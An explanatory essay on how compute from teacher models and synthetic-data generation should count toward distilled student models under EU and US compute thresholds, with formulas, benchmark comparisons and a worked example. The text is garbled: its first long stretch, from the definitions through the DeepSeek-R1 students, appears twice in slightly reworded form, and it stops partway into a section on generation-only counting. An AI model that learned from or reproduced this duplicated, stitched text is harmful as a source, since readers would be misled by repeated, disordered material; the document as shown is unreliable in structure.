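# Rules for attributing teacher and data-generation compute to student AI models

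## Teachers, students and the compute thresholds they face

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Several governments now use it to decide which models create legal duties for their developers, such as evaluating safety and reporting incidents. The amount of compute at which those duties begin is called a compute threshold.

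A threshold of this kind suits a model that a developer trains once, from scratch, on text that people wrote. But many developers now train models partly on the output of a larger model, a practice called distillation. The larger model is the teacher (the "parent model" in European guidance) and the smaller one is the student. Training the teacher may have taken hundreds of times as much compute as training the student. An attribution rule determines how much of the teacher's compute, if any, counts toward the student's total.

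### How a student learns from a teacher

The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety, defines distillation as training one model on another's outputs to replicate the other's knowledge and capabilities. "Outputs" can mean several things, and how much computation the teacher model must do depends on which kind is used.

A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In ordinary pretraining the target is the single token that comes next in the text. With soft labels, the target is the teacher's whole set of probabilities. Suppose the text so far reads "The capital of Australia is". Ordinary text teaches "Canberra" and nothing else, while a teacher might put 90% on Canberra, 7% on Sydney and almost nothing on "banana", and the student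 learns from all of it. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the quantity that the student minimizes at a given point as

loss = −Σ q(a | c) · log π(a | c)

where c is the text so far, q is the teacher's probability for token a, π is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. The teacher writes nothing here. It reads text that already exists and produces its probabilities in a forward pass, a single run of the model over that text.

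In the second form, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it. This doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities, which *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out are not exposed by many companies that sell access to closed models. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, notes that "distillation" originally meant training on the full probabilities, so purists would not use the word here. The wider sense is more useful for attributing compute, since the student depends on the teacher's computation either way. The teacher's text is a kind of synthetic data, and anyone who holds a copy can filter it, share it or train more models on it without running the teacher again. The student's developer may also know very little about where the text came from. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes authorized distillation,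 which happens inside one company or under a permissive licence, from adversarial distillation, in which outsiders covertly collect a model's outputs, often in breach of its terms of use. Those outsiders have no record of how much compute the teacher used.

In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text instead of the teacher, and the teacher scores it. This method is used because a student trained only on good examples gets no practice with its own mistakes. If it takes a wrong step in a mathematical solution, the teacher's original solution does not show how to continue from there. Song and Zheng cite an older result from imitation learning, in which small errors can compound, in the worst case, into a gap that grows with the square of the length of the task. Training on the teacher's probabilities at the point the student has reached reduces the problem, provided that the teacher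 can recover from the mistake.

The drawback is that the signal depends on the student's current state. The teacher has to keep running because the student changes as it trains, so last week's scores are out of date, and a different student would write different text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training system for on-policy distillation from an effectively unlimited number of teachers, each potentially with trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

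### What goes into a student

*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a joint essay by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, identifies three sources of compute behind a distilled model: training the teacher, using the teacher to produce the training signal, and training the student. The second is generation compute, which covers both writing and scoring text.

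Two rules of thumb are enough to estimate all three. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set out where they come from. In a forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter per token in all:

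- a forward pass takes about 2 × parameters × tokens;
- training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens.

Only active parameters count toward compute. Mixture-of-experts models use just a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and the rest perform no operations. Writing text takes about as many operations as reading it, so the first formula also applies to generation. Writing takes longer because the model produces tokens one after another.

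These approximations are good enough for the purpose. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. The formula is less accurate for small models that process long texts, because a larger share of their compute comes from operations that the parameter count misses. Errors of this size could matter for a model very close to a threshold, but they are trivial compared with the effect of counting or excluding the teacher's compute.

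Researchers who study distillation have had to face that question already, if only to compare methods fairly. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and wrote the cost of a student as a sum with two switches in it. With the rules of thumb filled in, lower-case letters for the student's parameters and tokens (n, d) and capitals for the teacher's (N, D), it reads

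total ≈ 6nd + s · 2Nd + t · 6ND

The three terms are the compute used to train the student, to have the teacher score the student's data, and to train the teacher. The weights s and t, each between 0 and 1, set how much of the teacher's scoring and training compute is counted. When both are 0, only the student's training counts. Setting s to 1 and t to 0 describes a developer who runs a teacher that already exists. Setting s to 0 and t to 1 describes a developer who trains a teacher but stores its probabilities and reuses them across many students. When both are 1, all of the compute is attributed to a single student.

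Other papers use different conventions. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) counts the student's training, the teacher's scoring and any text the student writes during training, but not the teacher's training. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) uses two conventions for one training method. It counts the teacher's forward pass if it happens during training, but leaves it out of the training run's compute if the probabilities were computed and stored beforehand, even though the operations are the same. A regulator who asked these research groups for "the compute of the student" would get figures that are not comparable.

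### Why laws count compute, and what distillation does to the count

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. European guidance uses 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. American laws set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues, who do not speak for the Commission, give four reasons for counting operations, even though operations are not dangerous in themselves. Compute correlates with capability. A developer can estimate it before training and know it before release. Outsiders can check it at least roughly without access to the model's internals. It also correlates with developers' financial resources, so a threshold applies only to those with the most.

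Distillation weakens the correlation between training compute and capability. According to Epoch AI's joint essay, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of a model's training compute when European legislators drafted the Act, and more of it reliably meant a stronger model. A good teacher gives a student more capability per FLOP of the student's own training than ordinary pretraining would. The essay's early example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT is old and tiny by present standards, but the largest developers have since adopted distillation. Meta, for example, trained the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one, Behemoth.

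A better-documented recent case is a family of open models from the French company Mistral. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes students of 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters that learned by soft labels from Mistral Small 3.1, a teacher of 24 billion. The students trained on between 1 and 3 trillion tokens. Qwen 3, a rival family from Alibaba that includes a model of the same size as the largest student, trained on 36 trillion. By the rule of thumb, the 14-billion student took at most 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP of its own training and its Qwen counterpart about 3 × 10^24, at least twelve times as much. The test scores, all from Mistral's own evaluation, are close:

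| Test (score in %) | Ministral 3 14B (student) | Qwen 3 14B | Mistral Small 3.1 24B (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 82.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 74.9 | 70.3 | 79.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 67.6 | 62.0 | 55.8 |

If a student can get about the same result with a twelfth of the compute, a threshold that counted only the student's own training run would be meaningless. The comparison somewhat overstates the savings from distillation, however, because the students inherited parameters from earlier training. Mistral cut layers and dimensions out of the teacher to make the 14-billion model, trained that, then cut it down again to make the 8-billion model, and repeated the process for the smallest, which therefore also benefited from the training of the two larger students. For later fine-tuning, Mistral used a different, stronger teacher,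 Mistral Medium 3, so the compute behind even a well-documented student can come from several models.

In the same case, generation compute can equal or exceed the compute used to train the student. For every token, the 24-billion-parameter teacher uses about 48 billion operations for scoring, and training an 8-billion-parameter student also takes about 48 billion. For the 3-billion-parameter student, scoring takes well over twice as many operations as training.

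A student that learns from a small, well-chosen set of examples can need even less compute. *Keeping up with the GPTs* looks at students of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 37 billion active parameters. They were trained on about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens. One pass over that set takes a 32-billion-parameter student less than 10^21 FLOP, not counting the pretraining of the Qwen2.5 model it started from, whereas Epoch AI puts R1's compute at 4 × 10^24. This student scored 94.3% on MATH against R1's 97.3%, and 62.1% against 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH but only 28.9% on AIME, a harder mathematics contest on which R1 scored 79.8%.

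Nobody knows well how large the saving is in general. The essay describes its evidence as patchy and offers only a weak guess that the saving is several-fold across a broad range of abilities, probably less than tenfold, and much larger if only a narrow skill matters. It also warns that distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use. For that reason, I would read the Mistral figures as near the upper end of what soft labels and inherited parameters can do together.

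## Teachers, students and the compute thresholds they face

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Several governments now use it to decide which models create legal duties for their developers, such as safety evaluations and incident reports. The amount of compute at which those duties begin is called a compute threshold.

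A threshold of this kind suits a model trained once, from scratch, on text that people wrote. Many models are now trained partly on the output of a larger model, a practice called distillation. The larger model is the teacher (European guidance says "parent model") and the smaller one is the student. Training the teacher may have taken hundreds of times as much compute as training the student. An attribution rule determines how much of the teacher's compute, if any, counts toward the student's total.

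### How a student learns from a teacher

The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety, defines distillation as training one model on another's outputs so that it learns to replicate the other model's knowledge and capabilities. "Outputs" can mean several things, and the teacher's workload depends on which kind is used.

A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In ordinary pretraining the target is the single token that comes next in the text. With soft labels, the target is the teacher's whole set of probabilities. Suppose the text so far reads "The capital of Australia is". Ordinary text teaches "Canberra" and nothing else, while a teacher might put 90% on Canberra, 7% on Sydney and almost nothing on "banana", and the student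 learns from all of it. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the quantity that the student minimizes at a given point as

loss = −Σ q(a | c) · log π(a | c)

where c is the text so far, q is the teacher's probability for token a, π is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. The teacher need not write anything. It can read text that already exists and produce its probabilities in a forward pass, a single run of the model over that text.

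When developers use generated text instead, the student trains on the teacher's output as it would on any other text. This does not require access to the teacher's probabilities, which many interfaces to closed models do not expose, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out. Purists would not call this distillation, because the word originally meant training on the full probabilities, as Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes. The wider sense, which includes training on generated text, is more useful for attributing compute because the teacher's computation contributes to the student either way.

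Text of this sort is one kind of synthetic data. Anyone who has a copy can filter it, share it or train more models on it without running the teacher again. The student's developer may know very little about how much compute went into the teacher. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes authorized distillation, which happens within one company or under a permissive licence, from adversarial distillation, in which outsiders collect a model's outputs, often covertly and in breach of its terms of use.

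On-policy distillation reverses the roles, so the student writes and the teacher scores. It does this because a student that sees only good examples gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. If the student takes a wrong step in a mathematical solution, the teacher's original solution doesn't show how to continue from there. Song and Zheng cite an older result from imitation learning, in which small errors can compound, in the worst case, into a gap that grows with the square of the task's length. Consulting the teacher at the point the student has reached reduces the problem, provided the teacher can recover from there.

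The drawback is that the teacher has to keep running, because the signal depends on the student's current state. The student's old text becomes outdated as the student changes, and another student would write different text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training system for on-policy distillation from an effectively unlimited number of teachers, each potentially with trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

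### What goes into a student

*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an essay Epoch AI produced jointly with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, identifies three sources of compute behind a distilled model: training the teacher, using the teacher to produce the training signal, and training the student. The second is generation compute, which covers both writing text and scoring it.

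Two rules of thumb are enough to estimate all of this. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set out the reasoning. In a forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter per token in all:

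- a forward pass takes about 2 × parameters × tokens;
- training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens.

The forward-pass formula counts only active parameters. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use just a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and the rest add no operations. The formula also applies to generation, because writing text takes about as many operations as reading it. Writing takes longer because the model produces tokens one after another.

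These approximations are good enough for the purpose. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. The formula is less accurate for small models that process long texts, because operations that the parameter count misses make up a larger share of their compute. Errors of this size could matter for a model right at a threshold, but they are tiny compared with the effect of including or excluding the teacher's compute.

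Researchers who study distillation have had to face that question already, if only to compare methods fairly. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and wrote the cost of a student as a sum with two switches in it. With the rules of thumb filled in, lower-case letters for the student's parameters and tokens (n, d) and capitals for the teacher's (N, D), it reads

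total ≈ 6nd + s · 2Nd + t · 6ND

The three terms are the compute used to train the student, to score the student's data with the teacher, and to train the teacher. The values s and t, each between 0 and 1, set how much of the scoring and of the teacher's training is counted. When both are 0, only the student's training counts. When s is 1 and t is 0, the total also includes scoring, which fits a developer who uses an existing teacher. When s is 0 and t is 1, the total includes the teacher's training but not its scoring, which fits a developer who trains a teacher, stores its probabilities and reuses them across many students. When both are 1, all three terms count in full toward a single student.

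Other papers count compute differently. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) counts the student's training, the teacher's scoring and any text that the student writes during training, but not the teacher's own training. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) gives two conventions for one training method. It counts the teacher's forward pass if it happens during training, but leaves it out of the training-time compute if someone computed and stored the probabilities beforehand, even though the teacher does the same work in both cases. A regulator who asked these research groups for "the compute of the student" would get figures that aren't comparable.

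### Why laws count compute, and what distillation does to the count

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. European guidance treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. American laws set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP.

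Erben and colleagues, who do not speak for the Commission, give four reasons for counting operations, even though operations are not dangerous in themselves. Compute correlates with capability. A developer can estimate it before training and know it before release. Outsiders can check it, at least roughly, without seeing the inside of the model. It also correlates with spending, so a threshold applies to the developers with the most resources.

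Distillation weakens the correlation between training compute and capability. According to Epoch AI's joint essay, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of a model's training compute when European legislators drafted the Act, and more pretraining compute fairly reliably produced a stronger model. A student with a strong teacher can gain more capability per FLOP of its own training than it would from ordinary pretraining. The essay's early example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT is old and tiny by present standards, but large developers have since adopted distillation. Meta, for example, trained the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one, Behemoth.

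A family of open models from the French company Mistral makes a better-documented recent case. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes students of 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters that learned by soft labels from Mistral Small 3.1, a teacher of 24 billion. The students trained on between 1 and 3 trillion tokens. Qwen 3, a rival family from Alibaba that includes a model of the same size as the largest student, trained on 36 trillion. By the rule of thumb, the 14-billion student took at most 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP of its own training and its Qwen counterpart about 3 × 10^24, at least twelve times as much. The test scores, all from Mistral's own evaluation, are close:

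| Test (score in %) | Ministral 3 14B (student) | Qwen 3 14B | Mistral Small 3.1 24B (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 82.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 74.9 | 70.3 | 79.3 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 67.6 | 62.0 | 55.8 |

The comparison makes distillation look somewhat more efficient than it was, because each student started with parameters that the teacher's training had already shaped. Mistral removed layers and reduced dimensions in the teacher to make the 14-billion-parameter model, trained that model, then repeated the process to make the 8-billion-parameter model and again to make the smallest. For later fine-tuning, Mistral switched to a different teacher, Mistral Medium 3.

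Generation compute is also substantial here. Scoring each token with the 24-billion-parameter teacher takes about 48 billion operations, the same as training the 8-billion-parameter student on it. For the 3-billion-parameter student, scoring takes well over twice as much compute as training.

Students that learn from a small set of examples can take even less compute to train. *Keeping up with the GPTs* looks at students of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 37 billion active parameters. Their training set held about 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens. One pass over that set takes less than 10^21 FLOP for a 32-billion-parameter student, whereas Epoch AI estimates R1's compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's figure excludes the pretraining of the Qwen2.5 model it started from. This student scored 94.3% on MATH against the teacher's 97.3%, and 62.1% against 71.5% on GPQA,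 a set of hard science questions. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH but only 28.9% on AIME, a harder mathematics contest on which R1 scored 79.8%.

Nobody knows well how large the saving is in general. The essay describes its evidence as patchy and offers only a weak guess that the saving is several-fold across a broad range of abilities, probably less than tenfold, and much larger if only a narrow skill matters. It also warns that distilled models may do better on the benchmarks their developers targeted than in general use, which applies to Mistral's scores too.

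Much of the saving from distillation is compute that someone else has already used. Busbridge and colleagues find that when the compute budget includes the teacher's training, a single distilled student always performs worse than a model of the same size that used the whole budget for ordinary pretraining. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or has other uses. A student's compute count can therefore be low because the operations were counted in another model's total, and an attribution rule determines whether they are also added to the student's.

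No such rule would fix every problem raised in Epoch AI's joint essay, even if every teacher's compute were known exactly. A FLOP spent on training a model to reason may add far more capability than a FLOP of pretraining. Between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, the score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48% to 77%. By the essay's guess, the additional training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Some of that gain came from letting the model think for longer when it answers. Tools such as web search and coding environments also raise performance after training has ended.

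### Three purposes of a count

Whether a rule is a good one depends on what the count is for, and the arguments for thresholds run several purposes together.

One purpose of a compute threshold is to predict capability. The European presumption uses the compute count in place of a judgement about what a model can do, before anyone has tested it. An attribution rule serves this purpose if two models with the same count tend to perform alike, regardless of who paid for the operations or how many other models' totals include them.

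Another use of compute thresholds is to identify well-resourced developers. Compute serves as a proxy for money and staff, so a good rule assigns high figures to companies that can afford evaluations and security. Erben and colleagues rely partly on this reasoning when they recommend using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead of tracking fixed levels of capability. Epoch AI's joint essay similarly suggests that compute could indicate which models deserve scrutiny without precisely predicting what they can do.

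The last purpose is to account for resources used, as Busbridge and colleagues do when they ask whether distillation is worth the compute it requires. In this kind of account, the combined total for all models must not exceed the number of operations that computers actually performed. If it does, some operations have been counted more than once.

Whether a teacher's compute is relevant to a student model depends on the purpose of counting it. Suppose a small firm trains a student on text from a freely available teacher. The teacher's compute is relevant to predicting the student's capability, because the teacher's text makes the student stronger. It is misleading for identifying rich developers, because the firm did not pay for it. For accounting purposes, the teacher's developer has already counted it.

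### A worked example

One hypothetical case can be used to compare all the rules. A teacher with 1 trillion active parameters trains on 20 trillion tokens. It then generates 2 trillion tokens of text, of which its developer keeps one fifth. There are 20 students, each with 8 billion parameters and each trained on 10 trillion tokens.

| Step | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
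| Training the teacher | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Generating the data | 1 trillion | 2 trillion (400 billion kept) | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Training one student | 8 billion | 10 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |

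## Counting only the student's own training

The narrowest attribution rule charges a student with the operations that adjusted its own parameters and with nothing else. In the cost formula of Busbridge and colleagues, both switches stand at 0 and a single term remains:

student-only count ≈ 6nd

If the student trained in several stages, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the developer adds up the compute from all of them. The student in the worked example used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 20 times below the European threshold for systemic risk and about 200 times below the American thresholds, but high enough for the model to count as general-purpose under European guidance. The teacher's training compute exceeds all of these thresholds.

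Most people also count this way in practice. Epoch AI says that current policies typically cover only the student's training run, and its published estimates include pretraining and post-training but not the generation of synthetic data. An industry brief from 2024 and the 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre come close to stating the rule explicitly.

### The industry brief

The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* sets out principles for reporting compute. An operation counts the same at any numerical precision. Calculations repeated only to save memory do not count, nor do discarded versions of a model. Approximations are acceptable if together they change the total by less than 5%.

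The brief contains nothing on synthetic data, teachers or distillation, so a developer has to infer whether to count a teacher's compute from the principle on what makes up a single model. If a developer combines several separately trained models and then trains the combination further, the Forum treats the result as one model and counts all of the computation. Models that have never trained together, such as a chat model and a separate safety filter, each keep their own count. Most teachers finish training before the student starts, and the two never train as one system, so the student's count leaves the teacher out. Epoch AI notes that Meta "codistilled" Llama 4 Maverick, which means that teacher and student trained at the same time, and it is unclear whether the Forum would count that as training together.

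The Forum's reasons for its exclusions fit teachers badly. It leaves out discarded branches because their information "is not explicitly included in the final model", and repeated calculations because they do not make the model more capable. A teacher's information goes into the student by design and makes the student more capable. On the Forum's reasoning, then, a company that trains a huge teacher, never releases it and sells only the students could not easily call the teacher a discarded branch.

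The Forum does not appear to have revised the brief. Its *Publications* page, whose newest entry is from July 2026, still dates the brief to May 2, 2024 and lists no later one on compute. However, the Forum wrote in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that distillation transfers capability "with minimal performance loss". This is in tension with the 2024 brief's recommendation to use training compute as a stand-in for capability, and the Forum has not published anything that reconciles the two.

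### The test in the European study

Erben and colleagues count everything by default and then define what a developer may leave out. For any doubtful computation, the developer asks two questions:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs specific to this model, which depend on the model's current state?

The computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. Ordinary training counts because of the first question, and self-play counts because of the second. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, is an example of self-play.

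The idea behind the second question is reuse. If the result of a computation could serve many different models, the authors compare it to the preparation of a dataset, which nobody adds to a model's total. Their annex therefore excludes data preprocessing, failed experiments, the training of models that generate data, and the inference that generates it. When a student trains on synthetic text, only the student's own operations on that text count. In the worked example this removes both the teacher's training and the 4 × 10^24 FLOP of generation. (The authors acknowledge that this sits uneasily with recital 111 of the AI Act, which names synthetic data generation among the activities that count.)

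The study also asks developers to estimate their compute in two ways. One starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed achieved. The other is the 6nd formula. In 23 comparisons from Epoch AI's data, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The authors take the geometric mean, the square root of the product, which in a typical case lies within a factor of about 1.18 of either estimate. (The annex names the harmonic mean instead, apparently by mistake.)

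They then round that 18% up to 20% and use it as a cut-off, which is four times the Forum's tolerance. Operations that together make up less than 20% of the total need no detailed tracking unless the regulator asks for it. They argue that compute thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten, so a 20% error matters only for a model already very close to a threshold.

### Preference tuning of Tülu 405B

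Erben and colleagues apply their test in detail to Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. After pretraining and a first round of fine-tuning, AllenAI used Direct Preference Optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

The developer collects prompts and has a pool of outside models answer them. The reference model, a frozen copy of Tülu from before this stage, answers them too. Another model, such as GPT-4o, grades the answers, and the developer pairs each better answer with a worse one. The reference model then computes its probability of generating each answer. During training, Tülu learns to favour the better answer in each pair, with these probabilities as a baseline.

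The study labels everything that this process needs or produces from A1 to A8:

| Artifact | Does its compute count? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A1: prompts | No | Reusable data |
| A2: outside models | No | They can serve other training runs |
| A3: reference model | Not as a separate item | Its training is Tülu's own earlier training |
| A4: answers to the prompts | No | Reusable data |
| A5: grades | No | Reusable data |
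| A6: pairs of answers | No | Reusable data |
| A7: reference model's probabilities | Yes | No use to another model |
| A8: Tülu's own probabilities during training | Yes | Part of the training step |

The compute that counts is for training and the reference model's scoring, which together take 8 operations per parameter per token. For 405 billion parameters and about 150 million tokens, the total is about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. The model's earlier training took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, some 80,000 times as much, so the developer could leave this stage untracked under the 20% rule. The stage still raised Tülu's average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. The proposal lets the regulator demand a full count because methods that use little compute can add abilities that matter for safety.

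For A7, AllenAI could calculate the reference model's probabilities before the stage began and store them on disk, so they do not depend on Tülu's state at each moment of training. The paper still counts them because no other model could use them. Some of the answers in A4 came from a frozen copy of Tülu and reflect what Tülu could do at that point, but the paper leaves them out because other models could train on the text.

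### Soft labels do not fit the test

Erben and colleagues list distillation from a teacher that provides soft labels as a model-dependent process. They later add that if the teacher is frozen and only runs inference, the inference should count but the teacher's training should not. For this kind of distillation, they therefore count more than the student's own training.

That result is hard to derive from the study's own test. In the loss formula for soft labels, the teacher's probability q(a | c) depends on the teacher's parameters and the text c. If the teacher is frozen and the text is fixed, q stays the same however much the student changes. The study's annex allows developers to exclude operations that "could be performed at any point without affecting training outcomes", and scoring a fixed text with a frozen teacher is a clear example.

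Developers do store these labels. In *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025), the teacher finishes its work before the student's training begins, and a small sample of its probabilities replaces the full set. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) presents a similar method that keeps only the teacher's top-ranked tokens at each position. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), the stored labels for 536,258 reasoning examples take up about 116 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop drive. The student reads them from disk instead of calling the teacher, and each training step takes 38% less time on average.

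Soft labels can also be stored without losing any information. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) proposes saving the teacher's final internal state for each token, from which a developer can later rebuild all of the probabilities exactly. In its example, the state takes 8,192 bytes per token, while the full set of probabilities takes 303,872. To rebuild the probabilities, the developer needs the teacher's output layer and must repeat its arithmetic for every token, so a small part of the teacher's work moves into the student's run. Any student with the same vocabulary can train on the stored files. The standard that excludes generated text should therefore also exclude soft labels on a fixed corpus.

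The classification can decide whether a student exceeds a threshold. Suppose the trillion-parameter teacher in the worked example had scored the student's 10 trillion tokens instead of writing text for it. The scoring would take 2 × 1 trillion × 10 trillion, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If soft labels count, as they do in the study's list, the student's total is about 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP and the European presumption of high-impact capabilities applies. If reusable results are excluded, the same student's total is 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

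On-policy distillation passes the test much more clearly, because the teacher scores text that the current student has just generated, and nobody could have prepared those scores in advance. Generating the student's text counts for the same reason.

Even here, developers have found ways to run the teacher before the student's training begins. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies methods in which a frozen reference model writes the text once, the teacher scores it once, and the student trains on the stored scores. If the regulator treated that text and those scores as the study treats Tülu's answers, the compute used to produce them would drop out of the count. These methods also reduce the compute actually used, which is a good enough reason to use them. However, *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) points out that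 a student that keeps reusing the same scores depends more heavily on their quality. Only live on-policy distillation, in which the teacher runs throughout the student's training, clearly belongs in the total.

Erben and colleagues list distillation as an open problem in their annex because it usually involves access to a teacher's probabilities or internal representations, whereas synthetic data does not. That distinction is getting harder to maintain. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described creating synthetic training data as one common use of distillation today. A regulator that counted the teacher's compute for distillation but not for synthetic data would have to treat the same teacher differently depending on whether the student was trained on its probabilities or its text.

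A separate problem arises when a developer builds a model from existing parameters. The study recommends counting the largest training compute of any model that went into it. For the Qwen-based students of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5's pretraining counts and R1's does not. Mistral made its 14-billion-parameter student by pruning the teacher. The study does not discuss pruning, but its recommendation seems to assign the student all of the teacher's training compute. A student of the same size that learned only from the teacher's text would be assigned none of it.

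### Why leave the teacher out?

One argument for the rule is that it treats companies equally however they obtained their training data. Suppose three companies train identical students on text of the same quality. One generated the text with its own model, another bought it, and the third paid people to write it. Counting only the student's training gives all three the same figure. Erben and colleagues want no distinction between synthetic data a company makes and synthetic data it buys. They regard both as efficiency gains, much like any other improvement in data quality.

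This argument gives only limited support for leaving out generation compute, because a rule that counted it for both made and bought data would also treat those two companies alike. The compute has to be left out altogether only if synthetic data must be treated the same as human writing. If the count is meant to predict capability, there is a good reason to treat them differently, because a strong model's output can pass on abilities that took that model an enormous amount of compute to acquire.

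The better argument for this rule is that it is easier to audit. It is hard to tell from a dataset whether a model wrote it, and harder to tell which model. The study's example is UltraFeedback, a preference dataset made with 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. Even with complete records, the authors see no reliable way to work out how much of an auxiliary model's training contributed to the quality of its data. The student's developer, by contrast, knows the model's parameter and token counts before training starts.

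But the difficulty is much smaller when a developer distils its own model, as Meta and Mistral did, because it also has the teacher's records. If the teacher runs live on the same chips as the student, leaving it out may even take extra work, because a hardware-based estimate counts all the chips' operations without separating them by model. For Mistral's 8-billion-parameter student, the teacher's scoring took about as many operations as the student's training, so a hardware estimate for a run with a live teacher would be about twice 6nd.

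The main objection is that the rule omits much of what made the student capable. Epoch AI argues that the teacher's compute largely determines what a student can learn. The Mistral comparison, in which a student roughly matched a model with twelve times its training compute, supports this. Erben and colleagues themselves cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on synthetic data. The fine-tuning used about 2% as much compute as the original training, so the 20% rule would not require the developer to track it.

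The omission also undermines one of the study's proposals for enforcement. Under this proposal, regulators would look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, since this could reveal hidden training runs. A well-distilled student would also perform unusually well for its declared compute, even if its developer had declared every operation the rule requires. To clear the developer, the regulator would need information about the teacher, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

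Erben and colleagues give two answers to the general worry that small models are becoming more capable. The AI Act lets the authorities designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold, and regulators can change the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Designation could work for individual students, but someone has to notice them first. Changing the threshold is less promising. Epoch AI doubts it would be enough, because developers are changing how they train models as well as making pretraining more efficient. To catch the student in the worked example, a regulator would have to lower the threshold from 10^25 to below 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That would also cover every model that used that much compute without a teacher and learned less from it.

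## Adding the inference spent on generating data

Under the generation-only rule, a student's total includes its own training and the operations that its teacher performed to produce training data for it. The teacher's training stays out. The formula of Busbridge and colleagues gives this result when s is 1 and t is 0, but it assumes that the teacher scores exactly the tokens on which the student trains. To cover text that the teacher writes, including text that nobody ends up using, the rule needs a separate token count:

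generation-only count ≈ 6nd + 2NG

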